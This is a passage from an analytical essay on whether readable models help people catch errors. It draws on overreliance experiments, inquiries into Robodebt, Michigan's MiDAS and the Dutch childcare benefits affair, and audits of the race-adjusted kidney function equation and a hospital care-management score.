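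The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overvalues such apartments because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the apartment's size. One of the two was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003), although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to catch the mistake more easily. Visibility had a small effect, accounting for just under 1% of the variation in how far people moved from the model's price.

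The other odd apartment was a real one with two bathrooms. It had sold for about $650,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. People made larger errors with a visible model than with a hidden one, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

The second experiment repeated the test on 750 new people, with prices cut to a tenth in case New York's prices had confused participants. The results were much the same. People who could see the model again did worse on the three-bathroom apartment, with visibility accounting for about 3% of the variation this time.

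### Why the formula got in the way

The researchers suspected two causes. One was information overload, because a screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment itself. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People who could see the formula guessed its inflated price fairly accurately and still had that guess in front of them when they made their own estimate. People who couldn't see it wrongly assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low a price for the model, which gave them a better starting point for their own estimate.

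In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw a model's predictions and could revise their estimates. People who could see the model's formula no longer did significantly worse on either odd apartment (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85).

This design also let the researchers measure how far advice moved people:

*weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|*

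Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The researchers had planned to compare the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature one, and the average weights, 0.64 and 0.60, did not differ significantly. Pooling the two visible versions and the two hidden versions does produce a significant difference, so seeing a model's formula may make people slightly more willing to take its advice after forming their own view.

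The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the anchor by no longer asking participants to guess the model's prediction. Half of them saw a warning on the odd apartments that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to consider it. Without the warning, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million with a visible formula and $1.32 million with a hidden one. With the warning, both averages fell to $1.27 million.

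The researchers also invented an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.1 million. Without the warning, people's estimates averaged $1.03 million with the formula visible and $0.92 million with it hidden. With the warning, the averages were $0.89 million and $0.84 million, and the gap was not significant. For both apartments, the gap without a warning was about a third of a standard deviation.

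The gap remained when the anchor was removed, so overload is the more likely explanation. The warning isn't a clean test of overload, because participants learned from it which apartments to doubt and why, and nobody recorded where they were looking. Still, the warning improved estimates more than hiding the formula did, and designers can add such warnings whether or not anyone can read a system's model.

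Forming a view first also helped in a simulated cancer search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared people who saw a computer's marks on a mammogram from the start with people who saw them only after searching the image themselves. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. But they missed 11% of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly, compared with 6% for the others.

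### When following a wrong model is reasonable

A person can follow a model's bad advice without relying on the model too much. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, you are right 60% of the time, and you can't tell which cases it gets wrong. You should follow it every time, even though you will be wrong in a fifth of cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore measures people's performance against the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. People may fall short of this benchmark because they misjudge the model's accuracy, or because they judge its accuracy correctly but use a poor rule for deciding when to follow its advice.

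Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, also used a rational standard, counting reliance as excessive when it exceeds what is reasonable given the available information. They controlled for people's prior beliefs. Without that control, a participant who would have reached the same answer alone could appear to rely on the model. They compared decisions made with a black-box model and with an interpretable one, and found that interpretable models can lead to overreliance. They call transparency "currently counterproductive" as a way to promote appropriate reliance.

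Overreliance also varied between models that the researchers considered equally interpretable. *What do we even know about interpretability?*, by the same three researchers, presented one model in two logically equivalent forms, a points score and a list of alternative conditions. For example, "one point each for A, B and C, act on two or more" is the same rule as "act if A and B, or A and C, or B and C". Participants relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole-number points with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the list. People may therefore scrutinize a formula that looks easy less than the same rule in a more awkward form.

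### Explaining a forest and disclosing an error rate

*Are you sure?* (Burkart, Robert and Huber, 2020) compared a readable model with a real black-box model. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, predicted Portuguese students' final grades on a scale from 0 to 20, using 14 facts about each student, such as study time and absences. They could revise their first guess after receiving advice.

One group received advice from a linear regression and saw which factors it used. The other groups received advice from a random forest with no explanation, a local explanation (the factors that mattered most for that student) or a global explanation (worked examples of three representative students).

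| Source of advice | Average error of advice | Weight of advice | People's error before advice | People's error after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 4.64 | 0.59 | 6.48 | 5.12 |
| Forest alone | 2.90 | 0.42 | 6.32 | 4.51 |
| Forest with local explanation | 2.90 | 0.56 | 6.01 | 3.70 |
| Forest with global explanation | 2.90 | 0.55 | 6.12 | 3.93 |

People gave the interpretable regression significantly more weight than the unexplained forest, although the forest was much more accurate. Explanations raised people's use of the forest to the level of the regression, and the local explanation significantly reduced people's errors. Burkart and colleagues conclude that people did not give the interpretable model more weight than the black-box ones, but this is true only of the forests with explanations.

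The explanations made people more willing to take advice that was usually good. This is a real benefit, but it is different from helping people catch mistakes, and the researchers did not plant bad advice to see whether people would reject it. The groups were also very small. The readable model was less accurate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of readability from that of accuracy.

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested how people respond when they learn only a system's accuracy. They had 645 people without medical training search 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. Most participants used a simulated aid that drew red boxes around suspicious areas and correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. Only some of them learned this figure in advance.

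Knowing the figure didn't change how many cancers people missed. It increased false alarms by 0.32 standard deviations for the 33% aid and 0.45 for the 67% aid, but didn't increase them for the 83% aid. The researchers also used signal detection theory, which separately measures people's ability to tell cancers from harmless images and their general readiness to report a cancer. Knowing the figure slightly reduced that ability and increased that readiness.

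Kunar and colleagues suggest that disclosure may have made people trust the aid too much. They also consider the opposite, that people stopped using an aid once they learned how poor it was. The comparison with unaided participants fits the second explanation better. People who knew the aid's accuracy raised about as many false alarms as people with no aid, whereas those who used the 33% aid without knowing its accuracy raised fewer.

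The figure was also easy to misunderstand. The 67% aid marked eight of the 12 cancers correctly, but it drew boxes in the wrong place on two of the images with cancer and on 47 cancer-free images. Only eight of its 57 boxes, or 14%, contained a cancer. A participant who took 67% as the chance that a given box was right would have been badly misled, even though the figure was accurate. Owners who publish error rates, as Cofone and Strandburg propose, would need to say both what share of real cases a system finds and what share of its warnings are correct.

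### Professionals and explanations in words

Written explanations can mislead people with medical training too. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with an AI system's support. The system gave no explanation, a written explanation, a heat map of the areas that influenced it, or both text and heat map. The written explanations led to overreliance, while the combination was the most useful. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) mentions one reason for caution about text, which is that models can produce sensible-looking explanations for incorrect predictions.

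Expertise in machine learning doesn't solve the problem either. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. The result is a difficulty for Rudin's argument, because one would expect practitioners like these to find a model's faults.

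Explanations can also affect professionals' confidence without making them more accurate. In a field experiment with counsellors who used risk predictions, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) found that counsellors became less confident when an explanation had little in common with their beliefs. An explanation that agrees with people's beliefs may give them an illusion of understanding. For instance, a judge who already thinks that unemployment makes people dangerous might feel surer of a high risk score after learning that unemployment contributed to it, even if the score was wrong.

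The type of explanation may matter less than other information about a case. Cau and Spano compared local and global explanations in two experiments, one on loan approval and one on screening job candidates. In both, the AI's confidence in its prediction was the strongest predictor of how well participants performed.

### When explanations help

Many earlier studies found that explanations did not reduce overreliance on AI, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed that they sometimes do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), the outcome depends on how much effort it takes to engage with the explanation and how much people gain from doing so. Accepting an answer takes almost no effort, so people will check it only if checking is easy enough or being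 right matters enough to them.

This may explain why the apartment formula helped so little. It showed people how the model calculated a price, but they still had to judge whether the price was reasonable. By contrast, a fact-checking system that points to the sentence contradicting a claim lets users check its answer by reading that sentence.

Warning people about an aid's weaknesses can also help. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) described a cancer-detection aid to some participants as more fallible. According to *The message matters* (2024), this reduced overreliance and made people more likely to search the image thoroughly. The later finding that disclosure increased false alarms doesn't necessarily contradict this, since people who distrust an aid may look harder and also report more harmless shapes.

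*Show me the evidence* (2026), which reports an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for overreliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI system and its reliability. In the apartment and mammogram experiments, getting people to examine the case first worked more consistently than telling them about the model. The 2026 paper also notes that overreliance can have causes other than trust, such as a wish to avoid responsibility for a decision, and showing people the formula would not address that wish.

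### What a person at a screen can't tell us

Most of these participants were laypeople with little at stake. In the first two apartment experiments they earned a flat $2.50, so they had no financial reason to study the coefficients. Burkart and colleagues paid for accuracy, but at most $2 per estimate. Randomised trials with judges and radiologists at work are a better guide to how professionals behave when their decisions have real consequences.

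The format may also encourage the carelessness that researchers then measure. Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that typical studies give people long series of similar decisions, which can make them complacent and doesn't resemble many real situations. Studies also differ in which mistakes they count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists 13 studies that reported overreliance but only eight that reported under-reliance, the rejection of good advice. An explanation that makes people accept more advice, both good and bad, will look worse in a study that counts only overreliance than in one that counts both mistakes.

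More importantly, these experiments mostly test people making an immediate decision, whereas Rudin also has in mind people who examine the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues examined their own model when they designed their test. They read the coefficients, saw that the one for bathrooms was unreasonably high, and invented apartments to exploit the fault. They note that this analysis would have been difficult without a visible model.

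An auditor, a journalist or a court's expert may have months to examine a model, and once one of them finds a fault, the owner can correct it for every later decision. A visible formula could therefore help get faults corrected sooner, even if it makes its daily users slightly worse at spotting individual errors.

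## Public inquiries into automated benefit decisions

Laboratory experiments are too short to show whether a readable rule gets corrected sooner. Public inquiries cover years and can establish who understood a rule, when, and what they did next. The best documented case is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. Its central calculation was simple enough for anyone to check with a calculator.

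### How averaging created false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019. By law, a person's benefit depended on their actual earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The overview chapter of the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) explains the method. Software compared the tax total with the income a person had declared, and the department asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't reply, couldn't account for the difference or agreed with the total, the software spread the total evenly over the period and treated the average as their actual income.

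Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit of $550, with no other income. They declare everything correctly and owe nothing. Their employer reports $26,000 for the year, so the software assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (an illustrative rate), then

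*apparent overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450*

Over 13 benefit fortnights, this comes to $5,850 of the $7,150 the person received. The scheme also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would raise the debt to $6,435.

Averaging income is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits don't. An official with a set of payslips could have worked through the averaging rule and found this mistake. The software also had faults that nobody could have found by reading the rule. It sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

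For years before Robodebt, staff compared tax and benefit records but treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. In 2015 the department tried a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff relied on the same tax data to raise debts when people didn't respond. After September 2016 it sent out 20,000 letters a week. The mistake of relying on this data to raise debts therefore predated automation, which greatly increased the number of people exposed to it.

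### What the letters left out

The people affected by the rule had little chance to read it, though officials could. In the first letter, the department told recipients to go online and confirm or correct their income. Many confirmed the yearly total because it was right, and nobody warned them that the department would then average it. The department later sent debt notices without explaining the calculation. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

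The scheme also made recipients responsible for disproving the debt. The department asked for evidence up to five years old, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By 27 January 2017, debts were based on averaging for 76% of the people in the online system, or 99,404 recipients, according to the department's figures.

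Outsiders quickly identified the fault. In December 2016, three months after the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the responsible minister about the errors that averaging produced. Newspapers soon reported many demonstrably wrong debts. The rule's simplicity probably helped, because critics needed only a few payslips to show what had gone wrong. If the department had estimated each person's fortnightly income with a neural network, critics would have needed far more cases to show that the method was at fault. The scheme still ran for almost three years after the council's letter.

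### Who knew, and why the scheme continued

The Department of Human Services ran the payments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind them. Lawyers at Social Services had doubts before the scheme began.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | Human Services keeps averaging in its plan |
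| February 2015 | A briefing tells ministers that the plan would need new legislation | Cabinet receives a proposal that doesn't mention averaging and says no new law is needed |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Welfare groups and the press describe false debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging can't prove them | Human Services corrects those cases but keeps the rule |
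| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice rejects averaging | Officials never have the advice finalised and don't act on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers reach the same view in a Federal Court case | Human Services recalculates the debt as nil, hoping to end the case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averages alone can't prove a debt | The government stops relying on them in November |

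The most important step came in early 2015, after Social Services had insisted that officials could not change how they calculated income without legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, then told Social Services staff that the revised plan would not use averaging. He also edited the Cabinet proposal to state that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The plan still depended on averaging. His lawyers denied that he had meant to mislead anyone, but the commission rejected this and thought the most likely explanation for his conduct was that a superior's constant demands had worn him down.

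The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme. Legalising averaging would have required a law that retrospectively changed the basis on which people had already received benefits. The royal commission thought such a law would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

Independent oversight failed even though the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, could see how the scheme's calculation worked. He examined its business rules in 2017 and reported that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". When he asked Social Services for its earlier legal advice, officials sent the 2014 opinion with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission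 found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled him. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Appeals didn't fix the rule. A determined person could win at the tribunal, but first they had to understand what had happened to them, which was nearly impossible from the department's documents. The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions, so one person's win did little to help others. Human Services should have referred these rulings to Social Services, which could then have considered an appeal. Instead it complied with each ruling but otherwise ignored them, so the fault continued for everyone else.

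### Debts, blame and compensation

The Federal Court approved a final settlement in June 2026. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each. The royal commission's totals are slightly lower.

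The 433,000 people with unlawful debts include some who did owe money. The settlement has a category for people whose debts, when correctly recalculated, were at least as large as the sums they had paid. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* gives a larger figure of about 648,000, but this is the number of people in the class action, which also covered people who received a letter and whose debts were then based on income details they had supplied themselves.

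The harm went beyond money. The royal commission heard from the mothers of young people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The 2026 settlement allows claims from people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

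Inquiries disagreed to some extent about individual blame. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister, failed to ensure that Cabinet knew what the proposal entailed and that the proposal was lawful. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, that commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the finding cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The two bodies considered different questions, since a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt. The anti-corruption commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It didn't refer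 Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime.

Under the settlement, the government will pay up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. This is in addition to $112 million from a 2021 settlement. Most people whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to finish by March 2027 and the individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

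SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. This is about the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to demand.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One was that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Another was to establish a body to audit such systems. These measures would have helped Robodebt's victims understand their debts, but critics already understood the rule by early 2017 and lacked only the legal advice. The commission also recommended that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation,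 and that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-level decisions. These two recommendations more directly address the reasons the scheme lasted.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake two years earlier. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes an agency under financial pressure. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties.

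*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, by Robert Charette (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), describes how MiDAS worked. Like Robodebt, MiDAS spread income evenly, dividing a quarter's earnings across its weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claimed benefits for the other nine would appear to have earned $400 every week. The software would treat this as a sign that they had hidden income while on benefits.

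MiDAS went further than Robodebt by automating the decision on whether people had lied. It sent them a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using. If they didn't answer within ten days, or chose an answer that the program treated as an admission, it could issue a finding of fraud without any staff member looking at the case. Michigan law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, on top of repayment. A person with a supposed overpayment of $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

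News reports and scholarly articles give several error rates for MiDAS. They differ because they cover different sets of cases:

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early review of automatic findings | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, findings by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, findings with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Carr reports the 93% figure as the system's error rate, alongside an estimate that it wrongly accused about 40,000 people. These percentages all give the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the chance that a claimant was falsely accused. Calculating that chance would require knowing how many claims MiDAS checked. If it had checked a million, for example, the roughly 34,000 false findings made by software alone would have affected 3.4% of them. Someone wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid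 because of an honest mistake.

Even when staff were involved, more than two in five findings were wrong. That was about half the error rate of the software alone. Human involvement may explain part of the difference, but nobody assigned cases to staff or software at random, and staff may have handled cases with stronger evidence of fraud.

The agency and its contractors could read these rules, but claimants received an accusation with little indication of its basis. When their lawyers asked for evidence, neither the agency nor the state could produce any. The state seized wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. The agency changed the system in 2015 after public criticism and reimbursed people for money it had wrongly taken. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million to compensate about 3,000 people for damage resulting from the accusations.

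### A learned model and a harsh rule in the Netherlands

Discussions of AI often present the Dutch childcare benefits affair as a disaster caused by a black box. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to score applications for childcare allowance. The model was trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and officials checked the highest-scoring new applications by hand. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

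In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International called the model a black box and reported that the officials who checked high-scoring applications weren't told why the scores were high. Parents didn't know they had a score. This is clear evidence of secrecy, but it doesn't show whether an expert with full access could have understood the model. An expert with a list of the inputs would probably have noticed immediately that citizenship was one of them.

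The model selected which families officials looked at, but what happened to those families next depended mostly on a legal rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers 90% of it, and a parent who should have paid €1,000 paid only €800. A proportional rule would base the allowance on the €9,800 actually paid, giving €8,820, and reclaim €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent would owe €9,000, 50 times as much.

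This makes it possible to roughly separate the two sources of harm. For example, officials might find such a gap in 100 of 1,000 families checked at random, and in 200 of 1,000 families picked by the model.

| | Families chosen at random | Families chosen by model |
|---|---|---|
| **Proportional repayment** | €18,000 | €36,000 |
| **All-or-nothing repayment** | €900,000 | €1,800,000 |

In this example, the model doubles the total and the repayment rule multiplies it by 50. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the separate wrong of singling people out by nationality, which a proportional rule would not have prevented. But the all-or-nothing rule would have caused harm however fairly families were chosen for checks.

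That rule was readable, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years, until October 2019. Officials also did much harm without the model. In 2014 a team pursuing suspected fraud stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency, before establishing what any of them had done. Officials labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which excluded them from ordinary repayment plans. Parents often couldn't find out which document was missing, and some who asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out.

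As in Australia, an insider gave a warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated the childminding agency's families wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers didn't follow the advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

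### Amsterdam tests a readable model

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it designed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun investigated the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint effort by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

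The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of learned model that people can inspect piece by piece. In its basic form it adds up a separate contribution from each input:

*risk score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)*

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as their assets or whether they have claimed before, and each *f* is a curve learned from past investigations. An analyst can plot all 15 curves and see exactly how much each fact raised a person's score. The designers left out nationality, gender and age. A high score led to an investigation by a person but did not by itself stop anyone's benefit.

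When the team tested an early version on past cases, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though nationality wasn't an input. The team reduced this gap by giving some training cases more weight. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over roughly three months. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

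Analysts could read every curve in Smart Check, but this didn't reveal either bias. They found both by comparing the model's errors across groups, which they could equally have done with a neural network. Being able to read the curves may have helped them work out what to change, but their correction for one group didn't carry over to new applicants.

The city was also unusually open. It described the model in a public register, consulted a council that represents welfare recipients and later gave the journalists access to the model and its results. The recipients' council opposed the project from early on because it objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, and explaining the model would not have resolved that objection. Amsterdam combined openness, a readable model, a small trial and officials willing to stop, so the case can't show which of them kept the harm small. The small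 trial alone would have limited the harm, since the faulty model scored only 1,600 applications.

### Evidence from case reports

The Robodebt commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. When the class action settled for $112 million in 2021, the claimants' lawyers had not seen many of the documents that the commission later made public. These documents contained evidence that no audit of the software's outputs could have uncovered, and they supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. The government then agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more in compensation.

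Inquiries can also establish the order of events, which helps to separate causes. In Australia the legal warning came before the software, so the difficulty of understanding the system can't explain why officials failed to act on the warning. In the Netherlands the all-or-nothing rule applied to families the model had never selected. Memories and motives are less certain. The National Anti-Corruption Commission complained that Withnell had given three different versions of the same events.

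Governments open inquiries only after disasters, so these cases can't show how often benefit systems go wrong. The inquiries also don't offer a good comparison with what came before. Robodebt harmed far more people than the 20,000 manual reviews a year it replaced could have, but the Robodebt commission's overview gives no error rate for those reviews, so it can't show how much more often Robodebt was wrong.

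## Audits of scores used in hospitals and courts

Audits directly measure how often a system was wrong, which public inquiries rarely show. Auditors compare the scores a system gave people with what later happened to them, usually for each group separately. They can do this without knowing how the system works.

Auditors mostly check two properties. One is *discrimination* in the statistical sense, which is how well the scores separate people who go on to have the outcome from people who don't. They usually measure it by AUC, where 50% is no better than tossing a coin and 100% is perfect. The other is *calibration*, which means that a given score has the same meaning in every group:

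*average outcome at score R in group A = average outcome at score R in group B*

A score can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. It can also be well calibrated for one outcome and badly for another, so an audit's result may depend on which outcome the auditors choose. Researchers have examined four widely used American scores, which range from a published equation to a formula kept secret by a company.

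### A published equation for kidney function

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), how fast the kidneys filter the blood. Measuring it directly takes an injection and several timed urine samples, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. US patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimated GFR (eGFR) falls to about 20. Waiting time is a major factor in who receives a kidney.

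For years, the most common equation raised the estimate for Black patients. *Low agreement between modified-Schwartz and CKD-EPI eGFR in young adults* sets out the 2009 version, known as CKD-EPI. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it is

*eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.993ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.159 if Black*

Without the last term, a 52-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 has an eGFR of 141 × 0.187 × 0.694 = 18.3, which is low enough for the waiting list. If his records describe him as Black, the laboratory multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 21.2, which is too high. The coefficient thus kept Black patients whose eGFR would otherwise have been between 17.3 and 20 from accruing waiting time. An older equation, MDRD, multiplied the result by 1.210, according to *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children*. This larger multiplier extended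 the range down to 16.5.

The coefficient came from studies in which Black participants had higher creatinine levels on average. Researchers attributed this partly to greater muscle mass, an explanation that doesn't apply to every Black patient, especially those frail from illness.

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, tested the equation on 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. They compared the estimates with direct measurements for the 311 patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. On average, the estimates were 3.1 points too high with the coefficient and 1.7 too low without it. Among patients with a measured GFR of 20 to 25, just above the threshold, the estimates were 5.1 points too high with the coefficient and 1.3 too high without it.

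The researchers also calculated when patients would have crossed the threshold under each version. Of 1,616 people who started above it, 462 fell below 20 during the study under the version with the coefficient and 589 under the version without it. The median time to reach the threshold was 13.9 years with the coefficient and 12.0 years without it.

The coefficient multiplied every Black patient's result by the same number, so it didn't change how they ranked against one another. An audit that measured only how well the score ranked Black patients would have found nothing wrong, even though the coefficient kept some of them off the waiting list.

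*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the coefficient, arguing that the 2009 equation gave the best approximation to measured kidney function. On this view, treating everyone with the same creatinine level alike means treating Black patients at an earlier stage of disease than others. Some of Zelnick and colleagues' data fit this argument. Among patients with a measured GFR of 40 to 45, the estimate was almost exactly right with the coefficient and 5.9 points too low without it. The case against the coefficient is therefore strongest near the transplant threshold, where an overestimate could do the most harm.

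### Giving patients their waiting time back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant policy, required race-neutral calculations of kidney function from July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to review their waiting lists and give Black candidates the time they would have accumulated under a race-neutral equation, as described in OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

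By June 2025, hospitals had corrected the records of 21,119 candidates, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026), which reports a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The median gain was 1.7 years. The mean was about 2.4 years because some candidates gained much more time.

When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change among other candidates. Rates then fell by 0.1 per 1,000 listings each month in both groups, so the decline doesn't suggest that the policy's benefit was wearing off. The study wasn't randomised, but a general increase in transplants is an unlikely explanation because other candidates saw no similar rise.

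The equation's simplicity helped with this correction, because anyone with a patient's age, sex and old creatinine results could recalculate the date on which the patient should have qualified. But at the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 104 of the 274 Black patients eligible for a correction lacked the necessary laboratory records. Only 109 received any time back, and nine had already died.

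*A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports research by Jesse Schold showing that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationally received a correction in about the first year. The proportion varied between transplant centres. Schold suggests that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results, in which case the corrections would have helped least the people who already faced other barriers.

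### A care-management score with the wrong target

Many US health systems use commercial scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, companies and hospitals apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

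"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (Obermeyer et al., 2019) used risk scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm calculated the scores from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically considered patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its care management programme.

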